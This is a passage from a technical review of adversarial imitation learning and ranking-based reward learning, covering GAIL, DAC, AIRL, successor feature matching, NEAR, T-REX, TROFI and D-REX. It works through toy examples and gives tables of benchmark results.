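*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) derives the entry for ln D − ln(1 − D) as follows. With the best discriminator, this reward equals ln(ρ_demo/ρ_π). Its average over the learner's own visits is −KL(ρ_π‖ρ_demo), the negative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so a policy that maximises the average reward minimises the divergence. This "reverse" form heavily penalises a learner for going where the demonstrator rarely goes, but penalises it only lightly for leaving out part of what the demonstrator does.

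All three formulas increase with D, but they differ in where they increase fastest. Between D = 0.5 and D = 0.8, −ln(1 − D) rises by 0.92, about twice as much as between 0.2 and 0.5, so it mainly encourages the learner to do more of what it does too rarely. ln D rises fastest when D is small, so it mainly discourages what the learner does too often. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compares more than 50 design decisions experimentally, including the choice of formula.

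### Rewards that lengthen or shorten episodes

The signs in the table matter whenever an episode can end early, because the steps after it ends implicitly get zero reward. The reward −ln(1 − D) is always positive, so it favours long episodes, while ln D is always negative and favours short ones, whatever the demonstrator did.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the effect of an always-positive reward with a task in which the demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Suppose the learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the step to the goal, and D = 0 for the step back. With −ln(1 − D) as the reward, these steps have rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 1.78 for the demonstrator's route and 2.44 for the detour,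 so the learner gets a higher return by taking the detour than by imitating the demonstrator.

They also trained a Hopper with a discriminator that had learned nothing and output 0.5 for every state and action. The constant positive reward was enough for a score of about 1,000, which was a third of the expert's score and better than behavioural cloning. A Hopper earns roughly the same score by standing still for a full episode, so a good score on this task is weak evidence that a discriminator has learned anything about hopping. The same formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations, on tasks in which a robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible.

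The reward ln D − ln(1 − D) can take either sign, but early in training nearly all the rewards are negative because the discriminator easily recognises the learner's clumsy behaviour. The agent therefore still often learns to end the episode.

The occupancy argument assumes that every policy's counts add up to the same total, 1/(1 − γ), which is true only if they include the time after an episode ends. The remedy is to include that time, as Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) does. At the end of each episode, in both the demonstrations and the learner's rollouts, DAC adds a transition into an absorbing state and a transition from that state to itself. An extra input marks the absorbing state, with a value of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The discriminator then learns a reward for the absorbing state, which replaces the implicit zero. This reward encourages ending the episode if the demonstrator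 spends more time in the absorbing state than the learner, and discourages it if the demonstrator spends less.

This reverses the result in the detour example. The demonstrator spends 98.0 of 100 discounted steps in the absorbing state, and the learner that takes the detour spends 96.1. With a discriminator fitted to these counts, the return is 70.0 for the direct route and 69.0 for the detour, even though −ln(1 − D) is still positive everywhere. In the experiments, DAC quickly learned the arm tasks from human demonstrations. It also reuses old experience to train both the policy and the discriminator, which cut the practice required by a factor of about ten.

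### AIRL: a reward inside the discriminator

GAIL's discriminator has no use as a reward after training, because at the optimum it outputs 0.5 everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a discriminator from which a reward can be recovered. Their method, AIRL, uses

D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / (exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s))

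where π(a|s) is the current policy's own probability for the action and only f is learned. The policy's reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), which works out as f − ln π(a|s), so the policy maximises f plus its entropy. At the optimum D is still 0.5, but now this means that exp f equals π(a|s). What remains in f is the log-probability of the demonstrator's action.

In the two-room example, where each step in room B earns one point, the maximum-entropy demonstrator moves to or stays in B with probability 71%. Training would therefore end with f = ln 0.71 = −0.34 for every step that leads to B and −1.24 for every step that leads to A. This is a valid reward, and it produces the right policy in these rooms, but it scores the demonstrator's choices rather than the rooms. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the environment's dynamics. To separate the two, they split f into a reward term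 g and a shaping term h:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

In the two rooms, the four values of f then force h(B) − h(A) = 1, which is the difference in soft value between the rooms, and g(B) − g(A) = 1, which is the difference in true reward. Fu and colleagues proved that in deterministic environments where the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers the true reward and h recovers the soft value, each up to a constant. They also tested whether g still works when the dynamics change, which is a separate question from imitation.

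As an imitation method, AIRL performed about as well as GAIL in their experiments, but Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) found in *f-IRL* that it performed poorly even after extensive tuning. They also dispute that AIRL minimises the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence between the states visited by learner and demonstrator. By their analysis, it approximates the forward divergence, KL(demonstrator‖learner), over whole trajectories, using sampling weights that may be biased. The one-line derivation above applies to a discriminator that can take any form, whereas AIRL's has the policy built into it.

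### The case against the game

One criticism of adversarial imitation is that training is unstable. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, describe how this happens. If the discriminator becomes nearly perfect, it gives all the learner's samples about the same low score, so the reward no longer shows which changes would help. If the discriminator keeps changing along with the policy, the reward the policy is trained to maximise keeps changing too. They show an adversarially trained policy that learned to walk and then partly lost the ability as training continued.

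The other complaint is that the rewards are only local. Ni and colleagues point out that an adversarial reward cannot train a new policy from scratch, so it is thrown away when training ends. In the two-room example, suppose the demonstrator crosses to B and stays, while the learner keeps crossing back and forth. The demonstrator's discounted count for crossing from A is 1 and the learner's is 5.26, so ln D − ln(1 − D) gives that action a reward of −1.66, even though crossing is what the demonstrator does in A. The reward is negative only because this learner currently crosses from A too often. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the reward is zero everywhere, and a new policy trained on it would learn nothing.

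Locality is not a problem for someone who only wants a policy, since occupancy matching was not designed to produce a lasting reward, but instability is a problem even then. The main responses either remove the discriminator or keep the adversarial game and improve one part of it.

### Replacing the discriminator

*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) returns to feature counts. Among all rewards that are linear in the features, with weights of bounded length, the one that most favours the demonstrator over the learner has weights proportional to the demonstrator's feature counts minus the learner's. It can therefore be found without training a discriminator. For the same demonstrator and learner in the two rooms, with one feature for each room, the differences are 1 − 5.26 = −4.26 for A and 9 − 4.74 = +4.26 for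 B.

The learner's feature counts change with every update to the policy. Successor feature matching (SFM) tracks them with a network that predicts the discounted sum of future features from each state and action. Multiplying these predictions by the reward weights gives the value of each action, so the method needs no separate value function. It also doesn't use the demonstrator's actions. SFM learns the features too, and features trained to help predict the next state worked best.

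On ten simulated control tasks with one demonstration each, SFM's average score was 16% higher than its competitors', including IQ-Learn and behavioural cloning, which, unlike SFM, saw the demonstrator's actions. Every episode lasted 1,000 steps, so termination bias did not affect the scores. SFM also performed almost as well with a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, while the adversarial methods got considerably worse, which is good evidence that SFM is more stable. Its reward is still as local as theirs, because the weights shrink to zero as the learner's feature counts converge to the demonstrator's. The return guarantee also covers only rewards that are linear in the learned features, and nobody can check whether the true reward is linear in those features.

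NEAR, the method of Diwan and colleagues, fixes the reward functions before policy training begins. It adds random noise to recorded transitions and trains a network whose slope points from each noisy transition back towards the original. The network's output, called an energy, is higher for transitions closer to the recorded ones and serves as the reward. With a lot of noise, the energy is informative far from the data but imprecise, while with little noise it is precise but useful only near the data. Policy training therefore starts at the noisiest level, moves to a less noisy one when the policy's return has improved enough, and moves back if the return drops.

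Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a leading adversarial method, on a simulated humanoid that learned from motion-capture recordings. The two methods had similar errors in body pose for walking (0.51 for both) and running (0.62 for NEAR, 0.65 for AMP). In most cases, the smoothness of NEAR's movements was closer to the human's. With only one recorded clip, NEAR did worse: its error was 0.66 against AMP's 0.41 on a mummy-style walk, and 0.78 against 0.58 on a spinning kick. NEAR has to model the whole distribution of the demonstrator's movements, which is hard to do from one clip, while AMP's classifier only has to separate two sets of samples.

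NEAR doesn't fully avoid the problem of a changing reward either, because the return often fell when training switched between the less noisy levels. With a fixed reward, part of the argument that the learner will match the demonstrator also no longer holds. In the reward ln ρ_demo − ln ρ_π, the second term lowers the reward for whatever the learner already does too often. NEAR's energy corresponds roughly to the first term alone, so in principle a policy could score well by endlessly repeating the most typical transition. Diwan and colleagues similarly report that the policy is prone to settling on a poor local solution if the recordings contain movements in both directions equally often.

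### Improving the parts of the game

*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the discriminator but changes the distance it estimates. The divergences in the table compare counts state by state, so they do not reflect how near the learner is to a state it has not yet reached. The Wasserstein distance does, because it measures the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. It is usually computed from straight-line distances between raw states, which can mislead. For example, two points on either side of a wall are close together, but the route between them may be long.

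LWAIL first learns a better measure of the distance between states. It trains a network on 10,000 transitions from random behaviour, 1% of the amount used later for practice, to predict which states can be reached from which. The network maps each state to a point in a new space where distance reflects how hard it is to get from one state to another. LWAIL then freezes this map and runs adversarial training in the new space.

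With one demonstration of states without actions, LWAIL averaged 99 on four MuJoCo tasks, compared with about 106 for the demonstrators. Without the map, it averaged 74. Nearly all of the gain came from Walker2d (62 to 107) and Ant (41 to 91), while Hopper hardly changed. The map's benefit was clearest in mazes. When Yang and colleagues slightly disturbed the starting position in a medium-sized maze, the score without the map fell from 118 to −17, while the full method's score stayed at 143.

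Distance alone does not explain the results, though. Adding the same map to an earlier Wasserstein method lowered its average from 90 to 53, and GAIL stayed close to zero with or without the map. GAIL's low score is probably partly due to the limit of one million steps, far below the 25 million it may need. LWAIL's reward also lies between 0 and 1, so it favours long episodes in the three tasks that end after a fall.

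Another approach is to start the game from a better position. An obvious way to save practice is to begin with a policy from behavioural cloning, but several groups have found that such a policy quickly gets worse once adversarial training starts. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain why. They bound the difference between the demonstrator's return and the learner's after K rounds of training. One term in the bound is

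(1/K) × [(demonstrator's lead under the true reward) − (demonstrator's lead under the initial reward)]

where the lead is over the initial policy. Cloning shrinks a different term, which measures how far the initial policy is from the demonstrator's. If the initial reward is random, the first updates push a good policy in arbitrary directions.

A better initial reward turns out to cost nothing extra. Under the maximum-entropy model,

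ln π_demo(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

which is the true reward plus potential shaping. Shaping changes the returns of all policies from the same starting point by the same amount, so it leaves every lead unchanged. In the two rooms, the policy that crosses and stays leads constant crossing by 9 − 4.74 = 4.26 under the true reward. Under the log-probabilities of −0.34 and −1.24, the returns are −3.41 and −7.67, and the lead is again 4.26. Cloning already estimates log π_demo, so a single round of supervised learning supplies both the initial policy and the initial reward.

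Xu and colleagues prove that their method, CoPT-AIL, has a better bound than adversarial imitation without pretraining, and they report that it outperforms existing methods in experiments. The identity assumes that the demonstrator behaves as the maximum-entropy model describes. A cloned policy's probabilities are also unreliable in states the recordings barely cover, so adversarial training still has to correct the reward there. The result shows that AIRL's entangled reward, the log-probability, is a good starting point for training even though it is a poor final reward.

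The formula that turns D into a reward is also open to improvement. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write new formulas by combining existing ones. They trained a policy with each candidate, measured the Wasserstein distance between its rollouts and the demonstrations, and kept the best formulas for the next round. After 200 candidates and three hours on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders, the winner was

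0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1), with x = ln D − ln(1 − D)

which simplifies to D³ / (D² + (1 − D)²). It gives 0.01 at D = 0.2, 0.25 at D = 0.5 and 0.75 at D = 0.8. GAIL's formula pays about a third as much at 0.2 as at 0.5, whereas this one pays about a twentieth. Chirra and colleagues argue that near-random behaviour therefore earns almost nothing, which leaves a clearer signal, and that keeping the reward between 0 and 1 also helps stability.

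On the game used for the search, the new formula improved the normalised score by 12.5% over GAIL. It also beat all the older formulas on two other simple games. But when Chirra and colleagues varied how they regularised the discriminator, the formula beat GAIL in only three of five settings. The formula doesn't correspond to any known divergence, so the matching argument no longer guarantees where training will end.

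The new formula is also positive everywhere, and the games can end early. Chirra and colleagues attribute the poor results of ln D and ln D − ln(1 − D) on the games to negative rewards that encourage early endings, so part of the new formula's advantage over those two may come from its sign. The simulated robot tasks are a cleaner test because their episodes have a fixed length. On those tasks, the new formula had a significantly higher mean score than the older ones, but its median was slightly below that of ln D − ln(1 − D).

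## Explaining a ranking of imperfect trajectories

Adversarial imitation can at best match the demonstrator, and maximum-entropy methods can handle occasional mistakes but not a demonstrator who is consistently bad. In the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues attribute this to searching for a reward that makes the demonstrations appear nearly optimal. If the demonstrations are poor, the best policy under such a reward is poor too. They propose searching instead for a reward that explains why some trajectories rank above others. This reward doesn't have to make any recorded trajectory optimal, so the best policy under it may be better than all of them.

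In the two-room example, each step in room B earns one point and γ is 0.9. Suppose one recorded robot stays in A, for a return of 0, and another crosses between the rooms at every step, for a return of 4.74. If we treat the second robot as an expert, we may conclude that crossing is the goal and train a robot that crosses forever. Now suppose we know only that the second trajectory ranks above the first and that the reward depends only on the room. Then B must be worth more than A, so the best policy is to cross once and stay in B, which returns 9, even though neither recording shows this behaviour. We need the assumption that the reward depends only on the room, because a reward for crossing would explain the ranking equally well. T-REX's reward network similarly receives only states as input.

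A ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which can't explain why one trajectory beats another. And bad trajectories cover parts of the environment that an expert would avoid, so the network can learn what not to do.

### How T-REX works

T-REX takes trajectories ranked from worst to best and trains a neural network to output a reward for each state. Adding up the outputs along a trajectory gives its predicted return. If trajectory j ranks above trajectory i, and their predicted returns are R_j and R_i, then

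P(j ranks above i) = exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

loss = −ln P(j ranks above i)

Suppose the better trajectory has a predicted return of 2 and the worse one a predicted return of 1. The probability of the correct ranking is e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the predictions were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. Training lowers the loss by raising the better trajectory's predicted return relative to the worse one's, and the gradient is larger when the order is wrong.

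The maximum-entropy model also gave 73% for two routes with returns of −1 and −2, because both formulas depend only on the difference between the returns. In that model, 73% was the probability that the demonstrator takes the better route, whereas in T-REX it is the probability that the higher-return trajectory is judged better once both are finished. T-REX makes no assumption about how anyone produced the trajectories.

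A dozen trajectories give only 66 pairs, which is very little data for training a network. T-REX therefore cuts a short snippet at random from each trajectory in a pair and ranks the snippets in the same order as the trajectories. Two trajectories of 1,000 steps contain about 900,000 pairs of 50-step snippets. Some of the snippet rankings are wrong, because a good part of the lower-ranked trajectory can be better than a bad part of the higher-ranked one.

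For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues trained an ensemble of five networks on different random pairs. They divided each network's output by its standard deviation, so that no network dominated, and averaged the results. They then trained a policy with this average as the reward, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Learning the reward this way is ordinary classification. It requires no interaction with the environment, and a single run of reinforcement learning afterwards produces the policy. However, T-REX freezes the reward before the policy starts to explore, so the reward's errors in states that no recorded trajectory reached are never corrected. The method in *Imitating the Imperfect* tries to reduce this problem by updating its scores with the agent's own rollouts. A network may also reward a feature that merely correlates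 with a high rank, an error known as causal confusion.

### Results on simulated robots

Brown and colleagues trained a PPO agent for 64,000 simulation steps and used its 100 saved policies to generate the ranked trajectories for the simulated robots. Each trajectory lasted 1,000 steps, and they kept only the worst ones by true return, in sets of different sizes. They trained the reward networks on 5,000 random pairs of 50-step snippets. The policy's reward also included the benchmark's control penalty.

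The table shows the distance each robot travelled. The scores for the learning methods are averages over five training runs. BCO is a form of behavioural cloning that first infers the missing actions, and GAIL received the true actions.

| Task | Trajectories used | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | PPO on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
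| HalfCheetah | worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 23.6 | 8.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant | worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant | worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

HalfCheetah provides the clearest evidence of extrapolation. Its episodes never end early, so a reward only for staying upright could not have produced these distances. On Hopper, GAIL also travelled further than the best demonstration with every set of demonstrations, although it is not designed to extrapolate. Its always-positive reward may have helped by keeping the robot from falling.

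The learned policies kept the style of the demonstrations. The worst HalfCheetah trajectories show a robot crawling, and T-REX learned from them to crawl faster. Only the largest set led to a nearly optimal gait.

T-REX failed on Ant. With 40 trajectories, it covered 7.3 units, far less than the best demonstration and less than BCO. With 12, it beat the best demonstration, but neither moved much. Brown and colleagues found that the predicted returns tracked the true returns less closely on Ant than on the other tasks, but did not explain why. The scores of slow Ants may depend mostly on staying upright and on the control cost, in which case their ranking would carry little information about moving forward.

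### Atari games

For eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues hid the score and the number of lives in the screen images given to the reward network, so that it could not read them. They again took the trajectories from a partly trained agent, 12 for each game. They also required the snippet from the better trajectory to start no earlier in the game than the one from the worse trajectory. This rule avoids comparing the opening of a good game with a late stage of a bad one, and encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses.

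The T-REX scores below are the best of three training runs, so they are higher than a typical run's. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which paid online workers ranked the same trajectories.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | BCO | GAIL | Workers' accuracy | T-REX, workers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 | 63% | 3,457 |
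| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 | 85% | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. But on Atari it also maps every learned reward to a value between 0 and 1, so surviving longer always increases the total.

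In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues tested how well agents score when they are rewarded only for surviving. The agents received a constant reward of +1 per step and trained with the same algorithm for the same 50 million frames. They scored 5,584 on Beam Rider, more than T-REX did, and 17,074 on Q\*bert. On Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can survive indefinitely by doing nothing, they scored 0 and 1. T-REX's scores on Enduro and Seaquest are therefore much better evidence of a learned goal than its score on Beam Rider.

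A high score can also come from a poor reward. On Q\*bert, the predicted returns did not extrapolate well to better play, but the policy found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in no demonstration. On Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear win or loss. On Space Invaders, by contrast, the network gave its highest reward to a screen with every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved.

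Brown and colleagues also trained T-REX on recordings of novice human players in five games, ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best player on Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It scored below the best player on Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600). Like Hero, these two games involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several objectives. *SPLASH!* (2025) suggests that different sections of a long task may not be comparable, which would make labels on snippets less useful.

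### Wrong rankings

To measure the effect of ranking errors, Brown and colleagues took the worst nine Hopper trajectories and repeatedly swapped neighbours in the ranking. Performance held up well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Swapping neighbours is a fairly mild error, at least when there are few swaps, because it mostly affects trajectories of similar quality.

The online workers made more mistakes. They watched pairs of videos with a short description of the game's goal and chose the better performance or "Not Sure". Brown and colleagues collected six answers per pair, used the most common answer and dropped pairs without a clear result. They report that the remaining labels were 63% to 88% accurate, but this range omits Enduro, where accuracy was 59%. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

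Label accuracy alone doesn't predict the outcome. Beam Rider's labels were only slightly more accurate than Enduro's, yet its score did not drop, while Enduro's fell from 587 to almost zero. The reason may be that survival is enough for a good score on Beam Rider but not on Enduro, as the results of the constant-reward agents indicate.

### When the learner is sure to beat the demonstrator

The T-REX paper gave no theory of when extrapolation works. The D-REX paper supplies a sufficient condition. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The features can be complicated, such as the outputs of a neural network's last hidden layer. The learner is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator if

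(optimal return − demonstrator's return) > d + 2e/(1 − γ)

where all returns are under the true reward, e is the largest error in the learned reward of any state, and d is the largest difference in any feature count between the optimal policy and the learner's. The right-hand side limits how far the learner can fall short of the optimum. The first term covers the learner's failure to behave optimally, and the second covers errors in the reward, added up over time. If the demonstrator falls short by more than this, the learner must be better.

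Suppose the learned reward in the two rooms is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, when the true values are 0 and 1. The largest error is 0.1, so the second term is 2. The best policy under the learned reward is still to cross and stay, so d is 0. A demonstrator who crosses at every step falls 9 − 4.74 = 4.26 short of the optimum, which is more than 2, so the guarantee holds. With learned rewards of 0.3 and 0.7, the best policy is the same, but the second term rises to 6, which is more than 4.26, so the guarantee no longer holds.

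The condition is easiest to meet when the demonstrator is bad, and it can never hold for an optimal one. Nobody can check it without knowing the true reward. It applies to any method that learns a reward, and rankings are used only to make the error e small. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that the theory guarantees better performance, not recovery of the reward, and they construct a counterexample to ranking estimators.

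### Why a ranking narrows the set of rewards

Suppose an agent chooses once among three doors. The expert takes door 1, door 2 is somewhat worse, and door 3 is disastrous. A reward of 1 behind door 1 and 0 behind the others makes the expert optimal but treats doors 2 and 3 as equally good. If door 1 later jams, an agent with this reward has no reason to avoid door 3. Ranking the three choices rules out this reward. The D-REX paper uses a similar example to show that a reward inferred from an expert can be superficial.

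The general argument is geometric. If the reward is w·φ(s), each ranked pair of trajectories requires

w·(Φ_better − Φ_worse) > 0

where Φ is a trajectory's discounted feature counts. This inequality keeps the weight vectors on one side of a plane through the origin and discards the rest. Knowing the optimal policy gives one such inequality for every other policy. A complete ranking of all policies includes those inequalities and adds more, so the set of possible rewards can only get smaller or stay the same. This doesn't prove that a dozen ranked bad trajectories are more informative than one expert, because a ranking of bad trajectories leaves out the comparisons with the optimal policy.

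To estimate how fast the set shrinks, Brown and colleagues assume that each inequality is drawn at random from all possible true comparisons in the environment. A plane through the origin cuts the space of weights in half, so each random inequality should remove about half of the remaining wrong rewards. After k inequalities, about 1/2^k of the wrong rewards are left. Removing 99% of them takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 inequalities, or seven in practice, which leave about 0.8%.

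Rewards close to the true one agree with it about most pairs, so they are the hardest to rule out. The halving estimate treats every wrong reward as equally easy to rule out. With only two features and inequalities in uniformly random directions, the average share of rewards left after k inequalities is 1/(k + 1). Seven inequalities therefore leave 12.5% on average, and removing 99% takes 99 inequalities. The halving estimate is more accurate with many features, because few wrong rewards are then close to the true one.

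The inequalities from real rankings aren't random, and Brown and colleagues say that sampling them randomly is infeasible in practice. Random sampling would require drawing pairs from all the trajectories the environment allows and knowing their true order. Recorded trajectories usually come from a few related policies, such as one agent at different points in its training, so many pairs repeat the same information. In the two-room example, if two trajectories are equally long, the one with more discounted time in B has correspondingly less in A, so every correctly ranked pair shows only that B is worth more than A. No pair after the first, which removes half of the possible weights, narrows them further. D-REX's noisy rollouts are more varied but still fall short of random sampling.

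Choosing the pairs carefully can reduce the repetition. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) selected the pairs on which an ensemble of networks disagreed most and labelled them by true return. On two maze tasks, the resulting policies reached 94% and 86% of the performance obtained with the true reward, compared with 78% and 72% for randomly chosen pairs. Random pairs did better on a traffic task.

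### Ranking a fixed dataset

T-REX still needs an environment to train the policy in. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on stored transitions, but each transition normally needs a reward. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) combines T-REX with offline reinforcement learning. The team, mostly from the games company Electronic Arts, had in mind game developers who have large logs of play at many skill levels but often no reward function.

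TROFI ranks some of the trajectories in a dataset, trains a reward network on snippets with T-REX's loss, and uses the network to label every transition. It then trains a policy with an existing offline algorithm, TD3+BC, which maximises the average of

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

over the stored states s and actions a. The first term favours actions with a high estimated value Q, and the second keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, since the value estimates are unreliable elsewhere. The number λ sets the balance. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar sequence for business software agents, with T-REX's loss followed by offline reinforcement learning.

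Sestini and colleagues describe the rankings as human preferences but produced them from the true returns. On 12 datasets for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, TROFI's normalised scores add up to 1,017. The same algorithm scored 992 with the true reward and 436 with a constant one, and behavioural cloning scored 583. The 1,017 is somewhat inflated because it uses the best result for each dataset from four settings, in which 5%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the trajectories were ranked. With the same setting for every dataset, the total is between 960 and 987. The learned reward therefore did nearly as well as the true one. Ranking only 5% of the trajectories, which can be as few as ten for Hopper, reduced performance only slightly.

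On some datasets, the learned reward did better than the true one, for example scoring 55.1 against 48.2 on medium-quality HalfCheetah data. There, the algorithm's value estimates followed the learned reward more closely than the true one (a correlation of 0.56 against 0.14). Simply rescaling the true reward also improved the policy, so the advantage seems to come from the learned reward being numerically easier to learn from, not from it describing the task better.

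Good results on fixed datasets can also be weak evidence about the reward. Using a different offline algorithm, Shin and colleagues scored 1,193 on medium-quality Hopper data with a constant reward and 1,152 with the true one. When the reward is zero everywhere, that algorithm reduces to behavioural cloning. Li (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline methods can perform well even with the true reward's sign reversed, because they are built to stay close to the data.

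This objection is weaker for TROFI's robot results, where a constant reward gave less than half the total. It is stronger for Sestini and colleagues' test in a 3D game, where TROFI scored 34.5, the true reward 34.4 and a constant reward 33.1. The same caution applies to their test of ranking errors, in which they randomly misplaced 20% of the trajectories. The score fell only from 34.5 to 33.8 in the game and from 92.5 to 90.0 on a HalfCheetah dataset.

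On a set of tasks with a simulated hand, behavioural cloning scored a total of 707 and TROFI scored 128. Replacing TROFI's learned reward with the true reward gave no improvement, with a total of 124, which suggests that the offline algorithm was the problem. When Sestini and colleagues replaced that algorithm with IQL, the total with the learned reward rose to 588.

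## Rankings produced without human judgement

Most of the rankings in the T-REX experiments came from the true score or from paid workers. A ranking can also come from the way the trajectories were made, if that gives a clue to their quality. Nobody then has to compare trajectories, but an assumption takes the place of the person's judgement:

| What sets the order | What ranks higher | Assumption |
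|---|---|---|
| Random actions injected into a cloned policy | Rollouts with less noise | The clone is clearly better than random and gets steadily worse as noise grows |
| Other handicaps, such as a smaller network | Rollouts of less handicapped policies | A bigger handicap always makes the policy worse |
| Time of recording during training | Later trajectories | The agent was improving |
| Time within a demonstration | Later states | The demonstration succeeds and makes steady progress |

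A vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, can also replace a person by comparing two clips and producing a preference label. According to *RDA* (2026), these labels are often sparse and do not give enough guidance for fine-grained control. The methods in the table don't need a judge of any kind.

### D-REX step by step

D-REX, the method of Brown and colleagues, turns unranked demonstrations into a ranking as follows:

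1. Clone the demonstrator with supervised learning.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At noise level ε, the agent takes a random action with probability ε at each step and the clone's action otherwise.
3. Rank every rollout with less noise above every rollout with more. Rollouts from the same level count as equal.
4. Train a reward network on this ranking with T-REX's loss.
5. Train a new policy on the learned reward by reinforcement learning.

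For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues cloned 1,000 steps of behaviour from a partly trained agent and made five rollouts at each of 20 noise levels. For the Atari games, they cloned ten demonstrations and made 20 rollouts at each of five noise levels. Each schedule gave 100 ranked trajectories.

Adding noise shows which features of the behaviour matter. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-room example crosses to room B, where each step earns one point, and stays there. As the noise increases, the clone spends more time in A, so the network learns to assign A a lower reward than B. A feature that is equally common at every noise level probably has no effect on the true reward, and the network can ignore it.

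Unlike T-REX, D-REX needs the demonstrator's actions for cloning, and it needs access to the environment to generate the noisy rollouts before reward learning starts. The highest-ranked trajectories are rollouts from the clone, so they are only about as good as the demonstrator, and D-REX has to extrapolate to recognise any better behaviour.

### Does more noise mean worse behaviour?

Brown and colleagues assume that the clone is much better than a random policy and that adding noise moves its performance steadily towards random. The first assumption fails in the two-room example if the demonstrator always stays in A. The clone then has a return of 0, while a robot that acts at random has an expected return of 4.5, so noise improves the clone and D-REX learns to prefer the wrong room.

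A demonstrator who crosses at every step is only slightly better than random, with a return of 4.74. The average return still falls as noise grows, but a single noisy rollout will often beat a clean one. Brown and colleagues' implementation for the robots therefore discards pairs whose noise levels differ by less than 0.3.

The D-REX paper also gives a theoretical argument. If the clone picks the best action with probability β and there are many possible actions, the share of wrong actions at noise level ε is

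1 − β(1 − ε)

A clone that is right 60% of the time is wrong 40% of the time without noise, 70% at half noise and 100% at full noise. The derivation assumes that each state has one best action and that β is the same in every state. It shows that mistakes increase with noise, but not that the return falls, since some mistakes don't affect the return and others end the episode. Brown and colleagues also bound how far the clone can fall short of the best policy. This bound loosens as noise grows, which doesn't prove that the actual return drops.

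The experiments are better evidence. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and seven Atari games, Brown and colleagues measured the clone's true score at each noise level and found that the average fell almost steadily until it reached the level of random play. But on most of the Atari games, a clone without noise often got stuck. In Breakout, for example, it could fail to launch a new ball after losing one. So a little noise helps, contrary to the assumption, and the lowest level in the Atari schedule is 2% instead of zero.

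### What D-REX achieved

Brown and colleagues trained three policies for each task and reported the one with the best true score. The last column gives the scores from their test with a constant reward for survival, which they ran only on the Atari games.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX (standard deviation) | Cloning | GAIL | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 (1,574) | 944 | 2,700 | – |
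| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 (96) | −116 | 85 | – |
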